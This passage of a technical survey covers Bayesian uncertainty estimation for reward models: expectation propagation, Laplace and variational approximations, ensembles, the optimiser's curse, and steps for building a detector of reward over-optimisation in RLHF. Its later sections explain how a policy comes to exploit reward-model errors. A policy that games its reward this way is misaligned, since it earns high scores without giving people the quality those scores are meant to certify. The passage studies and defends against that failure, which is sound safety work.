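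### Treating skills as independent

TrueSkill and Guiver and Snelson's algorithm both use a factorised approximation, which stores a separate distribution for each item and no correlations. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) describes this practice as near-universal in rating systems, because a large set of correlated variables is hard to represent. A full covariance matrix for Xbox Live's over 2 million subscribers in 2005 would have had over 4 trillion entries.

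The correlations matter because every comparison creates one. If A beats B, then A may be good or B may be bad. After three wins in the running example, each skill has variance 0.765, and the covariance between them is 0.235. The variance of the difference is

0.765 + 0.765 − 2 × 0.235 = 1.06

which gives the standard deviation of 1.03. Dropping the covariance gives a variance of 1.53 and a standard deviation of 1.24. That is slightly wider than the true spread after a single win, so the factorised summary has lost everything that the second and third wins contributed to the precision of the difference.

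The loss grows with the amount of data. Suppose that A and B have met 100 times and won 50 each, with standard normal priors. The posterior is then close to normal, and the standard deviations are:

| Approximation | Skill of A | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Factorised, correct variance for each skill | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Factorised, mean-field | 0.20 | 0.28 |

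Even when the factorised approximation gives each skill the correct variance, it makes the difference between the two skills look five times as uncertain as it is. Anyone using that spread to decide which comparisons to trust would distrust a pair whose difference the data determine well.

Mean-field variational inference, the method in the last row, errs in the opposite direction for the individual skills. Variational methods choose the simple distribution q that is closest to the true posterior p by some divergence. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, explains that EP and mean-field inference use the KL divergence in different directions. EP minimises KL(p‖q), which penalises q for missing places where p has probability. For a factorised q, minimising this over the whole posterior preserves the distribution of each skill, as in the middle row. Mean-field inference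 minimises KL(q‖p), which penalises q for putting probability where p has little.

The second penalty, KL(q‖p), produces approximations that are too narrow. The joint posterior of A and B is a long thin ridge because their skills can rise or fall together but cannot move apart. A factorised normal distribution cannot tilt to follow the ridge, so minimising KL(q‖p) shrinks it to fit within the ridge's width. In Minka's extreme case, p is a plateau formed by 100 identical normal curves side by side, and the best q under this kind of divergence is only as wide as one of them. The power of −1 in Guiver and Snelson's algorithm also tends to favour narrow approximations, although the NASCAR figures show no sign of understated spread.

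A factorised method that discards the correlation after every game, as TrueSkill does, gives results close to the mean-field row. Each update treats the two skills as independent and reduces the uncertainty in both. This also reduces the uncertainty in their common level, even though the games contain no information about it. After 100 even games, the standard deviation is about 0.20 for each skill and 0.28 for the difference. The error is usually smaller in a large league with varied opponents, because no single pair dominates the data.

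EP itself does not require factorisation. Minka gives a version for linear classifiers that keeps the full covariance, and a Bradley-Terry comparison has the same structure, with +1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. Let C be the covariance matrix of the cavity and u the column for A minus the column for B. If the four steps change the mean of d from m to m′ and its variance from V to V′, the update for all the skills at once is

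means: add u × (m′ − m)/V

covariance: subtract u uᵀ × (V − V′)/V²

where uᵀ is u written as a row. For K items this costs on the order of K² operations per comparison, which is easy for hundreds of items and impractical for millions. If responses occur only in isolated pairs, one covariance per pair is enough and nothing is lost.

### Order and convergence

EP extends assumed-density filtering, which visits each comparison only once. TrueSkill works this way between games, using each posterior as the next game's prior. The result of a single pass depends on the order of the comparisons. If A beats B twice and then loses, one pass over the logistic factors gives a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.98. If the loss comes first, the values are 0.47 and 0.96. The exact posterior has 0.45 and 0.95 in either case. Processing games in order makes sense for players whose skill changes over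 time, and TrueSkill can add a little variance between games to allow for such change. A fixed file of preference pairs has no meaningful order, so the dependence on order is an error, which further passes remove if they converge.

The updates in expectation propagation (EP) may not converge. Minka proves that for bounded factors, which include win probabilities, EP has at least one fixed point, a set of factors that further updates leave unchanged. It can have several, and a run that starts too far from one can diverge. In one of his test problems, where the task is to find the centre of a cluster hidden among unrelated points, the posterior had three separate peaks and ordinary EP did not converge. A restricted version did converge, but it captured only one of the peaks, as did Laplace and variational inference. Minka advises treating a failure to converge as a sign that the chosen family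 of distributions fits the posterior badly.

Bradley-Terry posteriors with normal priors are less prone to this because they have a single peak. The logarithm of each logistic or probit factor is also concave, so multiplying a normal distribution by the factor never widens it. Step 4 therefore never produces an approximate factor with a negative variance, which is a common cause of breakdown in other models. This does not prove that the updates converge, and Caron and Doucet cite the poorly understood convergence of Guiver and Snelson's algorithm as a reason to prefer sampling. When the updates oscillate, the usual remedy is damping, which moves each factor only part of the way to its new value and does not change the fixed points.

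In comparisons on larger problems, EP has generally done better than Laplace. Kuss and Rasmussen, in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, tested both against long sampling runs on two-class models and found EP superior and surprisingly accurate. Laplace remains popular because it is fast and simple, needing only one optimisation and one matrix of second derivatives. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, chose it for that reason to teach a robot arm a variant of mini-golf from human comparisons, while acknowledging that EP is more accurate. Their prior correlates the rewards of similar shots, so each comparison also changes the estimated reward and posterior spread of shots that nobody has compared.

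## From item skills to neural reward models

A response that a policy has just written has no record of wins and losses, as a team in a league does, and annotators will never see most of the responses a policy writes during training. The reward model scores each response using weights that all responses share, so the uncertainty of a score depends on how the response's features relate to those that the training comparisons tested. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) ask why a model designed for matching players in games should work for scoring new responses. Their answer relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts a text, and they derive how quickly a reward network trained on embeddings converges as data accumulate. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the reward remains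 underdetermined outside the region that the comparisons cover.

A full posterior would cover all of the network's weights, and there may be billions, far too many for an exact calculation. Practical methods therefore hold most of the network fixed and estimate the uncertainty in the rest. Their estimates leave out possible errors in the fixed part, which biases most of these methods towards overconfidence.

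### A Bayesian linear head

The head that produces the score is often a small linear layer applied to the language model's final hidden state, as Lambert (2025) describes in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The simplest Bayesian version freezes everything except this head. With z for the embedding of a prompt and response, and w for the head's weights, the reward is

r = w·z

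Let z⁺ be the embedding of the response that the annotator chose and z⁻ that of the other one. The Bradley-Terry probability of the choice is p = σ(w·(z⁺ − z⁻)). If each weight has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, the negative log posterior is, up to a constant,

½λ|w|² − Σ log σ(w·(z⁺ − z⁻))

Differentiating twice with respect to w gives the Hessian

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

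where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the training pairs. The Laplace approximation gives w a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹. Because the reward is linear in w, it is also normal:

variance of a reward = zᵀH⁻¹z

variance of a difference = (z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′)

If each response had its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, H would be the information matrix for item skills, with λ = 1/s². In real embeddings, responses share features, so a comparison between two cooking answers also reduces uncertainty about the reward difference between two answers about tax law, to the extent that both pairs differ in the same features.

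A toy embedding has three features: directness, format (1 for a bulleted list and −1 for plain prose), and topic, which depends only on the prompt. Annotators make 100 comparisons between responses with directness ½ and −½, and prefer the more direct one 73% of the time. Both responses are lists in half of the pairs and prose in the other half, so nobody chooses between a list and prose. With λ = 1 and p(1 − p) at about 0.2, the diagonal of H is 21 for directness and 1 for each of the other features. The comparisons reduce the standard deviation of the directness weight from 1 to 0.22 but leave that of the format weight at 1.

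This method takes little compute. Embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the size in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, give H about 17 million entries, and H needs to be inverted only once for all later responses. The spread is likely to be too small because the features are fixed. If the same comparisons were also used to fine-tune the features, the data are counted twice. The results also depend on the quality of the features. *RewardUQ* reports that methods with frozen features did significantly better when they started from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. When they started from a general language model, they did worse than methods that adapt the network.

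*RewardUQ* also leaves out the factor p(1 − p), following earlier work on choosing which comparisons to collect. New comparisons can then be added to H without recomputing the old terms. But since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, omitting it counts each comparison at least four times, which in the example reduces the spread for directness from 0.22 to 0.10. Multiplying all spreads by a constant can correct the average, but not the imbalance between comparisons, because an even match counts four times and one with a gap of 4 points counts about 57 times.

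### Measuring from a reference response

Comparing responses to the same prompt can't determine the zero point of that prompt's rewards. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), for example, the reward implied by a policy includes a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The topic weight has the same role in the toy example. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine it, and choosing between those responses doesn't require it.

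Suppose a new prompt has a topic value of 3 and the reference response is an indirect prose answer. One candidate is more direct, and the other is equally indirect but formatted as a list.

| Candidate | Standard deviation of its reward | Standard deviation of its difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prose | 3.16 | 0.22 |
| Indirect list | 3.16 | 2.00 |

Both candidates have the same reward standard deviation, even though 100 comparisons bear on the first change and none on the second. Nearly all of the 3.16 comes from the topic weight, which cannot affect the choice. The spread of the difference excludes the topic weight and shows that the list is the uncertain candidate.

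A natural reference is a response to the same prompt from the reference policy. An unusual reference response would add uncertainty, so averaging over several is safer. With a linear head, this only requires averaging their embeddings.

*RewardUQ* calculates its bounds on preference probabilities by adding the spreads of the two separate rewards. For the direct prose candidate, this gives a margin of 6.3 on either side of a predicted difference of about 1, so the probability could lie between 0.5% and 99.9%. Using the spread of the difference instead gives a range of 69% to 77%. Adding the two spreads can only overstate the uncertainty, because the standard deviation of a difference never exceeds the sum of the two standard deviations.

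### Raw embeddings instead of differences

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, propose a confidence width that resembles the linear-head formula. With e for the last-layer embedding, it is

width = b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + Σ (e⁺e⁺ᵀ + e⁻e⁻ᵀ)

The matrix M sums the embeddings of both responses, whereas H sums their differences. The consequence is visible if we split the contribution of each pair into two parts:

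e⁺e⁺ᵀ + e⁻e⁻ᵀ = ½(e⁺ − e⁻)(e⁺ − e⁻)ᵀ + ½(e⁺ + e⁻)(e⁺ + e⁻)ᵀ

The first part describes how the responses differ, and the second describes what they have in common. The annotator's choice gives information only about the first. M can therefore make a direction look known when no comparison has tested it. In the toy example, the diagonal entries of M are 51 for directness and 201 for format. With M in place of H and b = 1, the spread is 0.14 both for changing the reference from prose to a list and for making it more direct. The posterior spreads are 2.00 for the change to a list and 0.22 for the change in directness.

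The theorem behind the width has the same problem. It states that, for an infinitely wide network, the true reward lies within the width plus a constant with high probability. The proof uses an inequality from work on bandit problems, where each outcome depends on a single feature vector, but a human preference depends on the difference between two. Two sets of head weights that differ only in the format weight predict the same probabilities for all 100 comparisons, so the right side of the inequality, which measures the gap between their predictions, is zero. The left side, which measures the distance between the weights using M, is positive, so the inequality fails. Summing over feature differences would remove the conflict, apart from a small contribution from λI.

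The width may still be useful in practice. If training pairs differ in many ways at once, their embedding differences cover much the same directions as the embeddings. M also reduces the contribution of features like topic, so prompt offsets do not dominate the width as they can dominate the variance of a single reward. In experiments with a gold reward model, Zhang and colleagues found that the width grew as the proxy and gold rewards diverged. The width is better understood as a measure of how unfamiliar a text is than as a posterior spread. It is likely to be too small when a policy uses familiar features in a way that nobody has compared.

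This takes about as much computation as the linear head, and the features are again fixed. In theory b depends on the dataset and the desired confidence level, but Zhang and colleagues choose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 based on how training behaves. The width can therefore be used to rank responses by uncertainty, but not to estimate the error in reward points.

### Laplace-LoRA

Fixing all the features is a strong restriction, which low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can relax. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to each selected weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 8, this means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 17 million. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) estimate a posterior over these added weights with Laplace-LoRA, a method that starts from an ordinary fine-tuned model and leaves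 its weights unchanged.

A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has about 6 million adapter weights at rank 8, so the full Hessian would have 36 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA makes this manageable in four steps:

1. Replace the Hessian with the Fisher information, which is built from products of gradients and cannot produce a negative variance.
2. Treat each adapter matrix as a separate layer and drop all terms that link different layers.
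3. Approximate each layer's block by the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For one of the two, which would otherwise be as large as the original weight matrix, keep only a low-rank version.
4. Choose λ to maximise the estimated evidence on the training data, so that no separate validation set is needed.

The reward is not linear in the adapter weights, so the method linearises it around their fitted values. The variance of the reward is then gᵀCg, where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights and C is their approximate covariance. This is the linear-head formula with the gradient in place of the embedding. The same formula gives the variance of the difference between two rewards if g is the difference between their gradients.

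In their 2024 work on Bayesian reward models, Yang and colleagues apply Laplace-LoRA to a 70-million-parameter Bradley-Terry model. They use the variance of each response's reward on its own, which includes any uncertainty about the prompt's offset.

Several errors affect the result. Fixing the pretrained weights makes the spread too small. Dropping the links between layers can also hide the uncertainty that matters. Suppose two weights in different layers affect every training comparison only through their sum. If λ = 1 and the comparisons add 20 to each entry of the 2 × 2 Hessian, the standard deviation should be 0.16 in the direction of the sum and 1 in the direction of the difference, which the comparisons do not constrain. Without the terms linking the layers, it is 0.22 in both directions, which slightly overstates the uncertainty in the sum and greatly understates it in the difference.

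The method also takes more memory and compute to use than a linear head. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* that the method's matrices take a lot of memory and that every new input requires a backward pass through the model. Ordinary scoring needs only a forward pass.

### Variational methods

Variational methods learn the spread during training. They choose a simple family of distributions q and maximise

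average log likelihood under q − η × KL(q‖prior)

The standard value of η is 1. Samplawski and colleagues describe two versions for LoRA. The older one, BLoB, learns a mean and a variance for every weight in one of the two adapter matrices, which adds about 40% to the number of trained parameters. Their own, ScalaBL, limits the uncertainty to as many directions per layer as the LoRA rank. With rank 8 it needs about 1,000 extra parameters for a 7-billion-parameter model, and they used it on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Both avoid the backward pass but average over several sampled sets of weights, each of which needs its own forward pass.

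These methods probably give too small a spread, because both use independent normal distributions and minimise KL(q‖p), the combination that shrank the spread of individual skills in the previous section. ScalaBL also assigns no uncertainty to changes outside its few directions. Neither was designed for reward models, and a newer variational method, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), leaves reinforcement learning from human feedback to future work.

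The usual evidence for all these LoRA methods is better calibration on multiple-choice questions, which may not carry over to rewards. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, found that temperature scaling was often competitive on those tests. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number, so it can correct average overconfidence but does not distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Good results on tests where it does well are therefore weak evidence that a posterior widens where data are missing.

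Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build a variational posterior into the reward model itself. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model calculates

r = θ·Φ

where θ describes how strongly a response activates each of many factors, and Φ is the value of each factor across all responses. Every entry is non-negative and has a gamma prior that encourages sparsity. For each response, the language model outputs the parameters of a Weibull distribution, a simple distribution over positive numbers, for every entry of θ. The entries of Φ have learned Weibull distributions of their own.

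Duan and colleagues associate θ with aleatoric uncertainty and Φ with epistemic uncertainty. If we fix θ at its mean and treat the factors as independent, the epistemic variance of a reward difference is

Σ (θ(k) − θ′(k))² × variance of Φ(k)

This is the linear-head formula without correlations. It requires one training run with a slightly larger output layer. The language model's weights are trained but have no posterior, and the factors are independent under q, so the spread is again likely to be too small.

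Non-negativity is another limitation, because the posterior can be uncertain about how much a factor is worth but cannot allow for it lowering the reward. A factor that no comparison has tested keeps its prior, whose mean is positive, so activating it raises the expected reward. Under a normal prior centred on zero, activating it would leave the expected reward unchanged. A sparse prior keeps this increase small if its mean is close to zero. Duan and colleagues mainly test the model's accuracy and the quality of policies trained with it, so their results do not establish whether the posterior's spread tracks the model's errors.

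The weight η is another source of error. If q is flexible enough, changing η has the same effect as raising the likelihood to the power 1/η, so η = 0.1 counts every comparison ten times. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) prove this effect for a model that reads N example comparisons and then outputs a beta distribution for the probability that one response beats another. They reduce η in proportion to 1/N. For a uniform prior and a base weight of 1, the distribution that minimises the training loss is the posterior that would follow from N wins and no losses. Its mean is 67% and its standard deviation 0.24 with one example, compared with 94% and 0.05 with 16.

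This optimum depends on the number of examples and the chosen weight, but not on the pair. A real network will not reach it for every pair, because all pairs share the same parameters. Still, the loss does not train the model to be less confident about unfamiliar responses, so any drop in confidence there is a by-product of how the network generalises.

### Gaussian processes and expectation propagation

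A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on the reward function. Under this prior, any set of rewards has a joint normal distribution, and a kernel gives the covariance between each pair of rewards from their features. The linear head is the special case with kernel z·z′/λ. Bıyık and colleagues use a kernel that gives lower covariance to rewards whose features are farther apart, so the process can represent non-linear rewards.

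Linear and distance-based kernels behave differently far from the data. In the toy example, consider a response that exceeds the reference by 10 units of directness when no training pair differed by more than 1. The linear head predicts a gain of about 10 with a standard deviation of 2.2, because it assumes that the linear trend continues. With a distance-based kernel, the predicted reward and its standard deviation return to their prior values. This gives a better warning about extreme responses, provided that distance in the feature space reflects a meaningful difference between texts.

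Bıyık and colleagues also build the reference into the kernel, by setting the reward of an arbitrary point to zero. The prior variance is then zero at that point and rises to its full value far away, and the spread at any point is already the spread of its reward difference from the reference. This works for their robot because all of its trajectories share one scale, but with language models, each prompt would need its own reference.

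The features are fixed here too, and errors in the kernel can make the spread too large or too small. The main obstacle is computation, because an exact Gaussian process needs a covariance between every pair of rewards in the training data. For the 320,000 responses in HH-RLHF, the covariance matrix would have about 100 billion entries. Bıyık and colleagues had far fewer comparisons and few features.

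Expectation propagation (EP) is also an established method for learning from preferences with Gaussian processes. Bıyık and colleagues name it and Laplace as the most common approximations. No published reward model for language appears to use EP. *RewardUQ* reviews ensembles, dropout, Laplace approximations, models that output a variance, and measures based on the gap between scores, but not EP.

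Applying EP to a linear head would be straightforward. Each comparison depends on the weights only through w·(z⁺ − z⁻), so the one-dimensional steps in the previous section still work. The vector u in the update becomes C(z⁺ − z⁻), where C is the current covariance of w without this comparison. The number of operations per comparison grows with the square of the embedding size. For 4,096 features and the 160,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF, that is a few trillion operations per pass, which is feasible on one graphics processor.

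EP would probably improve only modestly on Laplace. Laplace is already accurate in directions with plenty of wins and losses, where the posterior is close to normal, and both methods return the prior in directions that no comparison has tested. EP would help most where there are only a few comparisons and they all went the same way, as in the three-wins example. It would not correct errors in the frozen features, which may well be larger than those it does fix.

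### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately, and its spread is the standard deviation of their scores. Each model is meant to be one plausible explanation of the data, so the models should disagree where the data don't determine the reward. In their 2026 benchmark, Samplawski and colleagues describe this as sampling, in principle, from the true posterior. The linear head shows how much this claim depends on the training procedure.

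The log posterior of a linear head has a single peak, so if the members differ only in their random seed and a penalty pulls their weights towards zero, they all reach the same solution and the spread is zero everywhere. *RewardUQ* instead pulls each member towards its own random starting point. Members then keep their different starting values in directions that the data do not test, but agree too closely in the tested directions because they all fit the same labels. Training each member on a different random resample of the comparisons restores the missing variation. The table gives the spread of each weight in the toy example, with starting points drawn from the prior.

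| Method | Directness | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace posterior | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ensemble pulled towards zero | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble pulled towards random starts | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Random starts and resampled comparisons | 0.22 | 1.00 |

Deep networks have many solutions, so members trained from different seeds usually disagree somewhat even without these measures. How much they disagree depends partly on the optimiser and the starting point, and may not match any posterior. Members also share their pretrained features and most of their data, so they can make the same mistakes, and their spread is usually too small where they do.

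Prompt offsets can have the opposite effect. If one model scores two responses at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 102 and 101, the difference is 1 in both cases, but each response's reward has a standard deviation of about 71 across the two models. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem with a penalty that keeps the two rewards in each training pair centred on zero, and calls this a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Subtracting each model's reward for a reference response before calculating the standard deviation removes the offsets completely.

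Full ensembles multiply the compute needed for training and scoring by the number of members. Training only separate LoRA adapters, or separate small heads on a shared frozen network, takes less compute. Monte Carlo dropout trains one model and switches off random parts of it each time it scores a response. Small ensembles also give noisy estimates of the spread in scores. If scores are normally distributed with a true standard deviation of 1, the estimate from five members will fall between 0.35 and 1.67 in 95% of cases.

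Yang and colleagues combine the two approaches by applying Laplace-LoRA to every member of an ensemble. They treat the members' errors as independent, so the variance of the average reward is the average variance divided by the number of members. If five members each have a variance of 1, the combined standard deviation is 0.45. But all five learned from the same comparisons, so a gap in that data affects them all. A more cautious approach is to treat them as five approximations to one posterior. The total variance is then the average variance plus the variance between the members' scores, which gives a standard deviation of at least 1.

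### Reward distributions for single responses

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead use a network with two heads, which output a mean m and a variance v for each response. The probability that A beats B is the average of σ(d), where d has a normal distribution with mean m(A) − m(B) and variance v(A) + v(B). Training maximises the likelihood of the annotators' choices. This method needs only one network and one forward pass, but it fits a single value for each weight, so there is no posterior over the weights.

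The variance v is closer to the item variance in Thurstone's model than to a posterior variance. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that in Thurstone's model each item's reward has its own variance. In TrueSkill's terms, v resembles β², which stays the same however many games a player has played, rather than the variance of the player's skill, which shrinks as the player plays more. *RewardUQ* accordingly classifies models with such a variance as measuring aleatoric uncertainty, and the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) associates epistemic uncertainty with models that learn a posterior over weights.

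Sun and colleagues explain that training reduces the variance when the model ranks a pair correctly and increases it when the model ranks the pair wrongly. This follows from the shape of the logistic function, and it makes v sensitive to inconsistent labels. But preference labels determine v only weakly. A reward difference with mean 1 and no variance gives A a 73% chance of winning, and so does one with mean 1.6 and a standard deviation of 2. If 73% of annotators chose A, both fit the labels equally well. Only the way the network shares m and v across pairs can distinguish them. For a response unlike any in the training data, v is the network's extrapolation and could be too high or too low.

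Sun and colleagues nevertheless report that their model detects both kinds of uncertainty. As they reversed more of the training labels, its uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as aleatoric uncertainty should. Its uncertainty was also higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary chat, which they interpret as epistemic uncertainty.

These results are hard to interpret because the reported uncertainty is not v. It is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses. For two responses with the same variance v, the overlap is

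exp(−(m(A) − m(B))² / 8v)

This is high whenever the means are close together. Reversing half of the labels removes any consistent preference, so the means should move closer together. The same could happen with unfamiliar text that the model cannot rank. Both results could therefore occur even if v never changed.

The overlap is also a poor measure of uncertainty for the responses that matter most in over-optimisation. With v = 1, two responses with equal means have an overlap of 1, while two whose scores differ by 7 points have an overlap of only 0.002. A response that scores far above all others therefore counts as almost certain, even if its high score is an error. During policy training, Sun and colleagues compare each new response with up to a million earlier ones, so the overlap rises again only once many of the policy's responses have similarly high scores.

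## Why selecting high scores selects uncertain ones, and how to build a detector

Posterior spread can signal over-optimisation only if it rises when a policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. The highest-scoring of several responses tends to have a positive error, even if the reward model is right on average. If some responses have larger errors than others, the highest scores come mostly from those responses, so the average spread of the selected responses rises. If all errors are about the same size, selection inflates scores just as much but does not change the spread.

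### The optimiser's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three options, each with a true value of zero and an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment rises to 2.04 with 30 options and 3.24 with 1,000. It shrinks as the true values move further apart, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their simulated figures did not change this pattern.

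*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof of the general result. Let k be the option with the highest score and m the option with the highest quality. Then

quality(k) − score(k) ≤ quality(k) − score(m) ≤ quality(m) − score(m)

The left inequality holds because k has the highest score, and the right one because m has the highest quality. Since m does not depend on the errors, the last expression averages zero when scores are unbiased. The selected option's quality is therefore lower than its score on average, unless the best option is always selected.

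The size of the shortfall is easy to calculate when everything is normal. Suppose quality has mean 0 and variance t, and the score is quality plus an independent error with mean 0 and variance s. The score then has variance t + s and its covariance with quality is t, which gives

expected quality given the score = score × t/(t + s)

If t and s are equal, on average half of a high score is error. Gao and colleagues use this formula to describe one component of over-optimisation in reward models.

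Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a version of this model on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, rewrites accepted at the first step looked 9.1 percentage points better than they were, and the formula predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the gap was 3.2 points and the prediction was 3.8. The predictions were close only on average, and those for individual settings were off by several points.

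### When error sizes differ

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 across a large pool of candidate responses. Half have precise scores, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and the other half have noisy scores, with an error standard deviation of 2. Average quality is the same in both halves. The table shows the effect of stricter selection.

| Candidates kept | Share of pool | Share that are noisy | Average error standard deviation | Average score | Average quality |
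|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 50% | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 1 | 26% | 64% | 1.46 | 2.16 | 0.78 |
| Score above 2 | 11% | 83% | 1.75 | 3.09 | 0.86 |
| Score above 3 | 4.7% | 96% | 1.94 | 4.01 | 0.88 |
| Score above 4 | 1.8% | 99.5% | 1.99 | 4.89 | 0.99 |

Scores have a standard deviation of 2.24 in the noisy half and 1.12 in the precise half. A score of 4 is therefore less than two standard deviations above the mean for a noisy candidate and more than three and a half for a precise one. Almost all candidates scoring above 4 are noisy, and a detector is built to catch the resulting rise in average error standard deviation, from 1.25 across all candidates to 1.99 among those above 4.

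The same score also implies a different expected quality in each half. At a score of exactly 4, the formula gives 4 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.8 for a noisy candidate and 4 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 3.2 for a precise one.

As the cut-off rises from 1 to 3, the average score nearly doubles, but average quality rises only from 0.78 to 0.88. Expected quality at a given score even falls over part of the range, from 0.86 at a score of about 2.3 to 0.80 at about 3.4, because noisy candidates make up a growing share of those with high scores. Gao and colleagues prove that if every error comes from the same normal distribution, gold reward must keep rising with the proxy reward, yet in their experiments it fell. Unequal error sizes can produce a fall, though the one here is tiny. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to reward models failing on responses unlike their training data, for example by still rewarding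 extra length after it has stopped helping.

With real reward models, error sizes should differ because comparisons cover some responses much better than others. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) gives an extreme example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The only data is one comparison, in which a beat b. Direct preference optimisation then drives the probability of b to zero, but nothing in its objective favours a over c, so a policy that produces c half the time fits the data perfectly. The posterior for c's reward would still be wide.

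### When the spread stays flat

If every candidate instead has the same error variance of 2.125, the average of 0.25 and 4, the error standard deviation is 1.46 for all of them. Candidates that score above 4 then have an average score of 4.61 and an average quality of 1.47. Selection has inflated their scores by more than 3 points on average, but their error standard deviation is the same 1.46 as before selection. In this case, average quality keeps rising with the score.

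The reported spread need not rise under selection. If the reward model cannot distinguish the noisy half of the mixed pool from the precise half, it reports a spread of 1.46 for every candidate. Selection picks the same candidates as before, and quality stalls in the same way, but the reported spread stays flat. The signal therefore works only if error sizes differ between responses and the posterior reflects those differences. Systematic errors, which the posterior doesn't capture, also leave the spread flat.

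### Why exact posterior means would not disappoint

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each raw estimate with its posterior mean before choosing. In the mixed pool, this means multiplying a noisy score by 0.2 and a precise one by 0.8. Candidates with a posterior mean above 1.6 make up 1.8% of the pool, the same share as those with a raw score above 4, but 99.5% of them come from the precise half. Their average quality is 1.96 instead of 0.99, and it equals their average posterior mean, so there is no disappointment. Stricter selection now lowers the average error standard deviation, so a rise in that average is a sign that the scores being optimised were not shrunk enough.

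The reason is that a posterior mean is already the average quality given all the data. The choice of k depends only on those data, so learning that k won adds no information about its quality:

average of quality(k) − posterior mean(k) = 0

The same argument applies to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, however strongly it is optimised, provided that the policy learns about true quality only through the data that the posterior is conditioned on. An exact posterior would score a response unlike any in that data at roughly its prior mean, so the policy would gain little by producing it.

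This guarantee holds only if the true rewards behave like draws from the prior and the likelihood is correct. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that people's priors are usually too wide, so some of the curse remains. For example, if we assume that quality has a variance of 4 when it is really 1, a noisy score of 4 gets a posterior mean of 2, although its expected quality is 0.8. Underestimating the error does more damage, since treating that noisy score as precise gives it a posterior mean of 3.2.

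Fitted reward models are further from the ideal because standard training, as Liu, Shi and Sun describe it, uses no prior. Weight decay and early stopping shrink the scores somewhat, but developers tune them for accuracy on typical responses, not to match the size of the errors on unusual ones. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that optimisation can exploit whatever errors remain, even in a highly accurate model. A Bayesian reward model also protects against selection only to the extent that its prior, features and approximations are right, and most approximations for neural networks tend to be overconfident.

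### Building the detector

If posterior means were exact, nobody would need an alarm. A detector is useful when the means are unreliable but the spread still shows roughly where they are unreliable. One could build it as follows:

1. Set aside a few hundred prompts that policy training does not use. For each one, draw several responses from the reference policy and keep them as the reference.
2. At regular intervals during training, draw a response to each prompt from the current policy. Compute the posterior spread of the difference between its reward and the average reward of the reference responses, which removes the prompt's arbitrary zero point.
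3. Average these spreads over the batch.
4. Compare the average with a threshold chosen in advance from held-out data.
5. Plot the average beside the mean reward and the KL divergence.

Averaging over many responses reduces the noise in variance estimates from small ensembles. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) puts the relative error of the variance estimate at about 71% for five members. Averaging over 200 responses would cut this to 5% if the errors were independent, but the same five models score every response, so some error remains however large the batch is.

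An average can also hide a problem that starts in a few responses. If 5% of responses go from a spread of 0.5 to a spread of 2, the average rises only from 0.5 to 0.575. Also recording a high percentile of the spreads in the batch would catch this.

Computing the spread of the batch's average reward difference also helps, and this is not the same as the average spread. Suppose each of 200 responses has a spread of 2. If their errors are independent, the average reward difference has a spread of only about 0.14. If every response has switched to bulleted lists and the data leave the value of lists uncertain, all 200 responses share the same error and the spread is still 2. Shared errors are the main concern because policies tend to repeat whatever trick raises the score.

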